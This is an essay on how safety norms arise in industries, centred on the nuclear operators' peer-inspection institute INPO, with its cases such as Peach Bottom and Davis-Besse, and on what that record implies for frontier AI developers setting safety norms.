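# Producers and Outsiders as Sources of Industrial Safety Norms, and What Their Record Implies for Frontier AI

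## Who can set a safety norm for an industry?

A safety norm is a rule or expected practice meant to reduce harm, whether or not the law requires it. Speed limits are safety norms, and so is a surgical team's practice of counting sponges before closing a wound. Such norms have come from both inside and outside the industries they govern. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another, fire insurers backed a laboratory that tested electrical goods, and legislators wrote standards for cars. Independent researchers pressed software companies to fix flaws, and airlines developed safety measures with their regulator.

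Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are at an earlier stage, and people disagree about who should write their safety norms. Some argue that only a frontier developer can, because nobody else knows enough to define safe practice or has the standing to get competitors to copy it. If they are right, anyone who wants AI to be safer has a reason to build frontier models.

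Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has made a similar case. On knowledge, its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. On standing, in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success gives the company a greater impact on policy and "industry norms". They call its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

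Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it claims only greater influence, not sole influence. In its 2023 essay, it asks for an institution able to work with large models, and an outside laboratory with deep enough access might qualify. It also said it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models, which would give part of the work to an outsider.

### Four jobs

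"Setting" a norm often refers to four jobs that different parties can do: writing the norm, checking that firms comply, paying for the work, and punishing breaches.

Britain's yearly roadworthiness test for cars, the MOT, is an everyday example. The government writes the norm in inspection manuals, which contain the processes and standards for the test, according to the *MOT testing guide for test stations*. A test station does the checking, but under the rules in *Authorised examiners* it must first satisfy a government agency, the DVSA, that it is of good repute and that its premises, equipment and staff meet the required standards. The motorist pays for the test, up to a maximum of £54.85 for a car, according to *Getting an MOT*, the government's page for drivers. The courts handle punishment, and a driver without a valid certificate risks prosecution and, according to the same page, a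 fine of up to £1,000. Test stations need oversight too, because a garage that wants repeat customers has a reason to pass a doubtful car, and one that sells repairs has a reason to fail a sound one.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compared US security rules in industries such as electricity, chemicals and health care. It found that all of them had an authority with resources and expertise, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, firms complied less. American health privacy law, for instance, has written rules and a federal office to enforce them, but the office's investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose substantially. The payment card industry writes its own security requirements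 and relies partly on scanning software to check them. Some scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) divide the work more finely, into rule making, implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. They plot voluntary schemes on labor, human rights and the environment on a triangle with states, firms and nongovernmental organizations at its corners. The closer a scheme lies to a corner, the larger that group's share in running it. They warn that each position is approximate, because a group may play a large role in one part of a scheme's work and a small one in another.

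The same caution applies to the argument about AI. Knowledge of frontier models qualifies a company to write a norm and to do some kinds of checking, but it does little to qualify the company to punish its competitors, who would have good reason to doubt its motives.

### Producers, outsiders and joint arrangements

A producer is a firm that makes or operates the technology the norm covers, such as a carmaker, an airline or a company that runs a reactor. An outsider sets norms for a technology it neither makes nor operates, such as an insurer, a test laboratory, a campaigner, a researcher or a legislature. Norm-setting is joint when producers and government agree on safety measures, but a government acting alone is an outsider. The insurer-funded American institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings is also an outsider, even though carmakers decide how to respond to a bad score.

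Producers can set norms in two ways, which discussions of AI tend to blur. One careful producer can set an example and hope that others follow. Anthropic's chief executive calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains it as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Alternatively, a whole industry can police itself through a common body. The usual precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in 1979. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on industry consortia in nuclear power and aviation to advise AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum.

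The argument about AI usually concerns a single company influencing its rivals by example, with no right to inspect them and no way to penalize them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) involved all the operators, so whatever it achieved is evidence about what companies can require of one another by agreement. It is much weaker evidence that one company's example could change how its rivals behave.

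The record of example-setting in AI is short and mixed. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's safety framework, which the company often cites as a success of the approach. Meta published its own framework 17 months later. Anthropic may have influenced Meta, or Meta may have acted for other reasons, but either way the delay is long by the standards of AI development. The essay concludes that a race to the top must be combined with "lifting up the floor", meaning rules that bind the companies least inclined to take part. Amodei has also moved somewhat away from relying on example, and now thinks that investment in preventing risks is not enough and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), a more skeptical observer, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with bold stands and a relatively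 strong safety culture, but still judges that culture inadequate. The most careful company in an industry can still fall short of what safety requires, and rivals who matched it would then fall short too.

### Why firms may take too little care

Precautions cost a firm money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. A firm can therefore free-ride, benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for its own. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of safety research at frontier developers, where the company that funds the research bears the cost up front and its competitors also benefit from the results. Mitch and colleagues add that a developer may hold back on security simply because it believes its peers are doing the same.

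Abbott and Snidal explain why safety norms are harder to spread than technical standards. When most manufacturers adopt the same plug, the holdouts have a growing reason to adopt it too, since their appliances will otherwise fit fewer sockets. But holdouts gain no new reason to take a costly precaution when most other manufacturers take it, so getting them to do so usually requires pressure from customers, insurers, fellow producers or the law.

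Such pressure can come from shared fate, where one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. This gives each company a reason to care how the worst of them behaves. Trout considers what an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the reputation of all frontier developers, by analogy with the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. But each firm can also free-ride on a shared reputation, so Trout classes it as a collective action problem, in which each firm acts sensibly for itself and the group ends up worse off.

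Insurance creates a different problem, moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care that comes from being insured. Moral hazard can grow as the insurer promises to cover more. Insurers can counter it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance reduces harm only where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates, and that they have done so in some cases but not in others.

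Private pressure sometimes fails, and then much depends on the regulatory backstop, a public authority that can punish the firm. The electricity industry is an example. The industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation grew out of the response to a 1965 blackout that cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Its standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them, as Mitch and colleagues recount. The body lobbied for legal powers and got them through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

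### What a comparison with other industries can show

Evidence of this kind has serious limits. There are few cases, and each industry has only one history, so we can't observe what would have happened without its safety body. Well-known successes are over-represented because an industry scheme that lapsed after a few years leaves little to study. Causes are also hard to separate. If accidents fall after producers begin to inspect one another, better equipment, stricter law and fear of lawsuits may explain much of the decline. Outcomes can be hard to measure even for rules still in force. Mitch and colleagues could not say which of their regimes produced the best security, because too little data on the firms' performance was public. They also caution that some features of a regime may be left over from a political bargain and should not be copied as if they were good design.

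The claim that only producers can set an industry's safety norms is easier to test than most. One clear case of an outsider whose norm changed what producers did is enough to refute it as a general rule about technology. Its defenders would then have to identify particular features of AI that make it different, such as how much an outsider can learn about a model without having trained it. History is less helpful for deciding which arrangement would work best, because a single success proves little about that.

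Arguments from nuclear history illustrate these difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that the domains are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies dominate AI whereas states controlled the early nuclear programs, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's risks.

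Hatz answers that much of this literature does not need the two technologies to be alike, and she describes three such uses of the analogy. First, writers borrow concepts from nuclear history, as when they rework the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Second, they draw warnings from it. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve US dominance, and a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Third, statesmen once seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear technology, which makes similarly radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. Even a difference between the technologies can be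 instructive if it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

This is a good defense of reading nuclear history, though Hatz's sample favors it. She included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so writers who rejected the comparison outright were unlikely to be counted. Some writers she did include are also wary. She cites Toby Ord's point that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's warning that they were reasoning from a single case with a possibly biased record.

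Her defense also does not cover a proposal that AI companies copy the nuclear operators' safety body. That would be a direct transfer of policy, which she says requires close similarity. The works on domestic safety regulation come closest to proposing this, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Some of the usual objections are weaker here because power reactors are commercial machines and, in the United States, companies rather than the military run the plants. The contrast between private AI and state-controlled weapons therefore matters less. But the speed of AI development and the disagreement about how dangerous AI is count against the comparison with reactors as much as the comparison with bombs.

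## How did nuclear operators come to police one another?

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at one of Three Mile Island's two reactors, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor's core melted. An industry investigation later found about two dozen contributing factors. In his 1979 talk *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby, the head of a Michigan utility, said the reactor would have escaped damage if almost any one of them had been slightly different.

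President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for a new regulatory agency with strict standards, but warned that meeting the government's requirements did not guarantee safety. The industry therefore had to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission wanted independent evaluations of how companies managed and ran their plants, and a network that would collect operating experience from every plant and quickly pass on the lessons. It also noted that state agencies controlled what utilities could charge, so a utility might put off a safety measure if it was unsure of recovering the cost.

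The utilities acted before they received this advice. In April 1979 eight senior executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, and a second industry committee soon recommended an institute to deal with how companies ran their plants. When the Kemeny Commission reported in October, it described INPO as "recently created". INPO now credits the commission with influencing the decision to create it. If so, the prospect of the commission's report probably mattered more than its recommendations.

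Selby said that nuclear power was on trial, "probably for its life". The utilities also hoped to avoid some of the tighter rules that the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was likely to impose. StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed nuclear safety in 2011, takes this point from the main history of INPO, by Joseph Rees. Selby's talk fits this well, because he told his audience that regulation did less for real safety than the utilities' own efforts.

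### Why it took an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear operators would owe the public after an accident. Under amendments passed in 1975, if the damage exceeded the insurance that one operator could buy, all the others had to contribute up to $5 million for each of their reactors. Every company therefore had a financial interest in how the worst one behaved, but before 1979 they had created no body to inspect one another.

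One reason is that $5 million was small compared with the cost of a reactor. The act also covered harm to the public, but most of the losses at Three Mile Island fell on the plant's owners, who had to clean up the ruined reactor and buy replacement electricity. The rest of the industry suffered in ways that Price-Anderson did not cover. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, reports in the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that 100 new plants were canceled after the accident and no new license was issued for 32 years. Weak demand for electricity and rising construction costs also contributed to the cancellations, but executives could see that one company's mistake had hurt them all.

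Before the accident, that danger was easy to ignore. Wallace counted a combined 400 years of American reactor operation without a major accident. Trout lists overconfidence and availability bias (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind) among the reasons firms take too little care over catastrophes. Rees found something similar in the utilities, which for two decades had a "fossil fuel mentality" and treated a reactor much like a coal plant.

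Operators were also tempted to free-ride, letting others pay for and undergo inspections. The Price-Anderson Act gave them a reason to worry about one another's safety but no right to inspect one another's plants.

### How INPO inspects its members

INPO describes its current methods in its section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company with a license to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and there are now 22 members. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and executives from the companies INPO inspects. This is an obvious weakness, although StoneTurn, again drawing on Rees, reports that the board rarely overrules the staff.

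The process starts with written standards, called performance objectives and criteria. They cover 15 areas, including maintenance, radiation protection, fire protection and the quality of a plant's leadership. Members help write them, but Wallace says INPO makes the final decision. The standards often go beyond federal rules, and they make no allowance for a company's circumstances. If a labor agreement prevents a plant from meeting one, INPO expects the company to resolve the conflict.

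About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares what it sees with the standards. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 specialists, who watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refueling and fire drills. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade-press article, says the team spends two weeks on site. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* says an inspection takes five to six weeks, which may include preparation and writing the report. Since 2021, INPO has alternated full reviews with visits whose team size depends on how well the plant is doing. A strong plant may see only a handful of people.

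Many of the inspectors work for other utilities. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and its members lend it others for 18 to 24 months at a time. People on loan make up about a third of the technical staff. INPO also expected to borrow some 650 people in 2025 for shorter jobs such as plant visits. These loans give INPO people who know how a reactor runs today, and they take home what they have learned at other plants. But the arrangement could encourage leniency, because a reviewer's own plant will later be reviewed, perhaps by someone from the plant he has just criticized.

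Lending people also creates contacts that outlast the visits. Reliabilityweb describes a case from 2006, when River Bend, a plant owned by the utility Entergy, had to reduce power and shut down because of problems that could have affected its fuel. One of the plant's operators called an engineer he had met on an industry committee, who worked for Exelon, a competitor. With his managers' support, the engineer spent a week at River Bend giving advice.

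At the end of an evaluation, the plant receives an overall score from 1 to 5, and the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive in person. The team often adds subjective comments to warn of trouble that has not yet affected the plant's performance, and INPO admits that these comments are often based on intuition. Government inspectors would find it harder to act on intuition because they normally need evidence that someone has broken a rule.

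Once a year, the utility chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst. StoneTurn calls this "management by embarrassment". The others in the room are likely the people whose opinion each executive values most.

Between visits, INPO collects reports of incidents. Members must report the most urgent within six business days and submit a complete record of any event within 90 days. Staff look for lessons that apply to other plants and send them out in reports at four levels of importance. Members must act on recommendations in the top two levels, and visiting teams check that they have. INPO also looks for patterns that no single plant could see. When emergency shutdowns became more frequent in late 2023 and early 2024, its analysts traced the equipment failures to four systems, including the pumps and pipes that feed water to the plant and the main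 transformers, and called on both suppliers and operators to make changes.

INPO separately evaluates its members' training programs, and an independent board decides whether to accredit them. Accreditation must be renewed every six years, and the board can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts that the standards the board upholds meet the federal training rule, so a private body helps show that companies comply with it.

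This happens largely out of public view. Members must not share INPO's evaluations with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and INPO asks them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words might appear in a newspaper. StoneTurn recounts that INPO fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader over access for nine years and won in 1993. Rees obtained internal documents only because one INPO member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

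In 1985 a group of the industry's own leaders produced the Sillin report, which recommended publicly naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to StoneTurn, this was the report's only recommendation that the industry rejected. StoneTurn thinks the rejection was a mistake, because publishing the names would give INPO more power over its members. Customers, investors and neighbors cannot put pressure on a badly run plant if they do not know which one it is.

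### What stood behind the peer pressure

Wallace writes that some member companies challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives led to more authority for the institute and more accountability for its members. If a company will not cooperate now, INPO's chief executive speaks first to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

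INPO's founders saw early that suspension would mean little unless membership had benefits, so they tied it to insurance. In 1979 Selby said that the utilities were working on better insurance for their plants and that they would probably have to participate in INPO to get it. Membership would be voluntary, but he expected every utility to join for the insurance.

The industry's insurer is now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. The utilities have told INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. INPO's ratings also influence what a company pays for insurance and, according to Wallace, how much cover it can get. The other owners help pay for a carelessly run plant's claims, so they have a direct reason to want INPO's findings taken seriously.

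Insurers do not seem to have routinely threatened poorly run plants with their most severe penalty, cancellation. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was still recommending that persistently poor plants "should face the threat of insurance cancellations", as StoneTurn quotes it. The council would hardly have needed to recommend this if insurers were already doing it.

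The NRC can order a plant to close, which neither INPO nor NEIL can do. INPO has tried to stay separate from the regulator, but the two exchange data under a formal agreement, and NRC staff may observe some evaluations if the companies consent. If INPO discovers that a company has broken federal rules, it tells the company to report itself, and if the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. NRC staff can also read INPO's assessments at the plants to check for anything they have missed. A manager who ignores INPO therefore risks attention from the NRC.

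The possibility of new rules for all operators added to the pressure. After the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked to nuclear power for lessons. It thought that hazardous industries improve mainly because the public and the government would not let them operate if they had many accidents. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* comes from nuclear executives' sense that they shared a fate.

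These pressures sometimes worked without a formal order. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the oil spill commission that during INPO's first 15 years, it had persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems. Ellis had an interest in presenting INPO as strong, and companies may have agreed partly because they expected the NRC to step in if they refused.

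### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Rees describes the case at length. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by TMI-Alert, a local group critical of nuclear power, gives dates and quotations, many from newspapers and NRC documents.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. A year later the plant was worse, and the evaluators listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of which concerned how people did their jobs. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman, Lee Everett. Pate called the standards at the plant "unacceptably low" and warned that its careless handling of radioactive material might spread contamination beyond the site. He told Everett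 that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change and made that clear to his staff.

The NRC's assessments of Peach Bottom in mid-1986 conflicted. In June its annual report described the plant's operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude toward safety. That same month the NRC fined the company $200,000 over an incident with the rods that control the reactor's power, having doubled the original $100,000 penalty because of the company's record. In July it told a congressional committee that Peach Bottom was one of the ten most hazardous plants in the country. The company seemed more interested in opening a new plant at Limerick than in running Peach Bottom safely.

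On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. More than two years had passed since INPO first reported the decline, and 14 months since Pate's letter to Everett. In that time INPO had failed to get the company to fix the plant or stop running it.

Philadelphia Electric was slow to change even after the closure. INPO returned in the fall and put the plant in its lowest category. In one control room, 22 of the 23 technical drawings the team checked were out of date, although poor control of such documents had been a known problem since 1980. More than 6,000 maintenance requests were still open. The team also found little sign that anyone had held senior managers accountable for the plant's condition.

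The company responded with a plan to reorganize. The NRC put off its review because the plan did not address weaknesses at the top of the company, and in January 1988 Pate attacked a revised version. He wrote that substantial improvement was unlikely because most of the managers who had been ineffective for years would still hold the key jobs. He also said that the plan would not bring the change in corporate culture that the company needed.

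John Austin, the company's president, resigned on February 3, and Everett retired in April. TMI-Alert says Everett left as a direct result of INPO's criticism, and StoneTurn, citing Rees, also credits INPO with getting the plant's managers replaced. But by then the company was under other pressure too. It was paying about $5 million a month for replacement electricity, and in February the state's utility commission ordered it to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant could restart. Pennsylvania's governor had also asked the NRC to hold public hearings on the company's management.

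INPO identified the problem early and told the company plainly that its leaders were the cause. The NRC's order made ignoring that advice expensive. Publicity may also have helped. Everett had been able to disregard a private letter for two years, but by early 1988 INPO's criticism had reached the press despite its secrecy rules. Philadelphia Electric still resisted further disclosure, and it appealed when the governor ordered it and INPO that September to release their files on the plant.

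## Did policing one another make nuclear plants safer?

American reactors have improved greatly since their operators founded INPO. In 1980 they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have made by running at full power all year, a ratio called the capacity factor. By 2002 they produced about 90 percent. Over the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one, and the combined radiation dose of a typical reactor's workers fell by more than four-fifths. The NRC's count of significant events, the more serious mishaps and equipment failures, also fell sharply from the late 1980s on.

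The gains have lasted. INPO reported in its section of the NRC's 2026 report that the median capability factor, which excludes losses outside a plant's control, was above 93 percent at the end of 2024. Radiation doses were close to their lowest ever. But progress has become harder. The industry wants to halve the number of consequential events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering from the 2021 level, and INPO admits that this "is proving to be challenging".

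Most of these figures measure reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. A plant that puts off an inspection to keep running will have a better capacity factor that year. Meltdowns are so rare that their absence at American plants since 1979 is weak evidence about how much the risk has fallen.

INPO's campaigns against particular problems offer more direct evidence. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of serious failures in plants' main generators doubled, and the shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialists to review generators in 2004 and stopped once performance had improved. After a series of basic mistakes by operators in 2016, it made more than 20 visits over the next two years, and it reports a lasting improvement. But INPO steps in when a problem is unusually bad, and some of these problems ease without help. Measuring the effect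 of the visits would require comparing these plants with similar ones that INPO left alone.

### The MIT simulation

INPO's supporters sometimes cite a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). The thesis used system dynamics, a method that represents an organization as a set of quantities that affect one another over time. A modeler might assume, for example, that better training reduces mistakes, which leaves staff more time for maintenance, which prevents further breakdowns. A computer then calculates how the quantities would change under those assumptions.

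MIT researchers had already applied system dynamics to nuclear power. *System Dynamics Analysis of Financial Factors in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Turek, 1995) examined the role of money. Kent Hansen advised both Turek and Khan. Khan modeled how information flows between INPO and the industry and how INPO runs itself, then linked this model to an existing one of a nuclear utility. According to the summary in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Khan found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when the work was meant to improve safety.

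This is weak evidence that INPO made real plants safer. Khan set out to depict "the learning effect that INPO has", so the existence of some effect was closer to an assumption than a finding. A simulation like this can show how shared information might improve a plant's performance, but not how American plants would have performed without INPO. Shutdowns and output are again only partial measures of safety.

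The thesis helps explain why utilities kept paying for INPO. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. But that cost would have given utilities a reason to prevent shutdowns even without INPO.

### Other reasons plants improved

The government became stricter just as INPO was starting work. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an account sympathetic to the industry's critics, describes new requirements for evacuation plans and harsher penalties for breaking safety rules. The NRC hired 146 inspectors and later added more. In 1991 it issued a rule requiring operators to monitor whether their maintenance was working. Miller's *Maintaining the Atom* (2019) covers the rule's long development. One operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, said in the NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results* that the agency's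 performance indicators had motivated companies to do better, citing trends such as fewer unplanned changes in power.

Enforcement probably does not explain everything, because it weakened while output was still rising. According to The Nation, congressional Republicans threatened the NRC's budget in the 1990s, and the agency's fines had dropped markedly by the end of the decade. Yet American plants set a record for electricity output in each of the four years to 2002, according to Electricity Forum's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Retains Excellent Safety Rating* (2003). But the equipment and procedures that the NRC had demanded in the 1980s remained in place, so its earlier strictness may still have been helping.

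Operators also had more practice. Many American reactors were only a few years old in 1980, and their staff would have learned from experience under almost any system of oversight. Aging had the opposite effect, as leaks and ruptures in steam generator tubes during the 1980s reduced plants' output and caused several events that INPO considered significant. The wider economy may also have raised the capacity factor. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO regulates plants far better than the NRC does, attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to demand catching up with an oversupply of power stations.

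In the late 1990s, some states began to make power plants compete to sell electricity, and a few large companies bought up reactors. Owners now lost revenue directly when a reactor was offline, and a company with many reactors could move good managers and methods between them. Critics feared that competition would make plants less safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998 for its report *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. It warned that equipment was wearing out faster than expected while owners were cutting costs, but thought careful attention could keep plants safe.

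Researchers can estimate the effects of deregulation by comparing states that adopted it with states that did not, but they have no such comparison for INPO because every operator joined. Operators also joined at about the time the NRC was rewriting its rules. Khan's simulation does not solve these problems. Walker and Wellock, the NRC's historians, call their conclusions about events after 1979 "preliminary and tentative" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). INPO very likely contributed to the improvement, since it found serious problems at plants such as Peach Bottom and pressed for change, but nobody has shown how much it contributed.

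### Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, while the industry was setting its output record, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was never designed for the purpose, still held back the pressurized water. If it had failed, the NRC says, the reactor would have lost cooling water and its emergency systems would have had to take over. In 2004 Congress's audit office, the GAO, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

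An earlier INPO evaluation of Davis-Besse is public because Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, published a comparison of INPO and NRC assessments of 56 nuclear facilities in December 1993. INPO had evaluated the plant that January and found five weaknesses. Control-room crews communicated poorly in some simulated emergencies, and the plant reported equipment failures to INPO late or not at all. INPO also questioned the accuracy of the devices that measured workers' radiation doses and found that the plant did not sufficiently test radiation workers' practical skills. Many radiation technicians did not know the lessons of past overexposures in the industry. INPO's executive summary discussed only the plant's strengths. In an April 1994 letter to Senator Howard Metzenbaum, the NRC said that its own assessment of Davis-Besse substantially agreed with INPO's.

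None of the five findings concerned the reactor lid, and the evaluation took place nine years before anyone found the hole, so it is poor evidence that INPO missed the corrosion. But some of what INPO saw looks more important in hindsight. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* says that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not adequately reviewed relevant experience at other plants. INPO exists largely to spread such experience. In 1993 it saw that Davis-Besse had failed to pass on information about its equipment and to teach some staff the lessons of earlier accidents, but it did not consider either problem serious enough for the summary.

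The regulator, the NRC, did no better. In late 2001 it let Davis-Besse delay a shutdown needed to inspect for cracks. James Dyer, who oversaw the region for the NRC, said in August 2002 that the plant had received little attention in the preceding years because the agency thought it was a good performer. INPO could now make the same mistake, since from 2021 it has sent smaller teams to strong plants on alternate visits. The case for doing so depends on past performance being a good guide to hidden damage, which it was not at Davis-Besse.

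INPO did better after the discovery. A senior representative helped investigators from FENOC, the plant's operator, assess its managers' decisions. In a report to the industry that November, INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. In 2003 it began visiting plants to look for leaks and corrosion in their cooling systems.

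*Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer 2002) reports that the company proposed installing a leak detector that a dozen European and Canadian plants had already used for a decade, and that it would be the first in the United States. Neither INPO nor the NRC had persuaded or required American operators to install one.

### Who may read INPO's reports

The public learned what INPO thought about Davis-Besse in 2002 because someone leaked its report to *The New York Times*. Ten years earlier, a court had made such reports much harder to obtain legally. The Critical Mass Energy Project, Public Citizen's nuclear campaign, had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for INPO's reports on plant incidents, which INPO had given the agency voluntarily on condition that it keep them confidential.

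In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NRC, holding that the government may withhold commercial information provided voluntarily if the provider would not normally release it to the public. The campaigners objected that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, so INPO's cooperation was not really voluntary. The court answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

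INPO defends secrecy by arguing that plant staff would otherwise be less frank, and that its own staff could find it harder to criticize a plant bluntly if outsiders might misuse their words. Public comparisons can also mislead. INPO judges plants against standards that rise over time, so a plant can meet every federal rule and still receive a long list of criticisms.

When INPO's findings are private, people who live near a reactor cannot check whether they are sound or whether anyone acts on them. The NRC can read the reports but may not use them. After Public Citizen published its comparison, Senator Metzenbaum asked the agency to explain the differences. The NRC then discovered that a supervisor who should have read the Davis-Besse evaluation had never done so, and that supervisors responsible for other plants had not read theirs either. The agency started to correct the problem, which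 it might not have noticed if the findings had remained private.

Inspectors need workers to speak candidly, which justifies keeping what individual workers tell them confidential. Candor is a weaker reason to keep a plant's overall score secret, although managers might conceal more from INPO if they expected the score to become public. Full secrecy also makes INPO's effect harder to study, because outside researchers cannot test whether poorly rated plants later have more accidents or whether INPO's advice helps them improve.

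### The start-ups of 2026

INPO has relied on every operator being a member, and it is now struggling to recruit newcomers. The Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot program to build advanced reactors that aims to sustain nuclear reactions by July 4, 2026. In April, Camacho reported that only one of them, Natura Resources, was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Operators of licensed plants hold a separate membership, but many of the new developers want to own and run their reactors as well as design them.

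Few of the others had refused outright. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might take part in INPO's programs. Two companies did not reply to Camacho, and another two replied without saying whether they would join. Aalo Atomics said INPO's model might need careful adaptation for smaller reactors. That is a fair point, since INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants. Place agrees that the new designs are different, and he has invited newcomers onto a committee that advises INPO on how to support them. INPO's supplier program already had 11 companies, and it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more.

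The start-ups have a financial reason to delay joining INPO. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses question any expense that does not contribute directly to profit, and that start-ups have not yet seen INPO's benefits for themselves. But the established utilities would share the damage from an accident at a start-up's reactor. Insurance may eventually lead some start-ups to join, as Selby expected in 1979 that it would for the utilities.

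The NRC is planning fewer inspections at power plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the cuts partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That is a reasonable description of the existing plants, but a poor reason to relax oversight of companies that have not joined INPO. INPO's influence has also depended partly on the NRC, as it did at Peach Bottom. Aalo says it cannot fully commit to INPO's framework until it better understands how the NRC will oversee small commercial reactors.

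## Has the nuclear operators' model worked in other industries?

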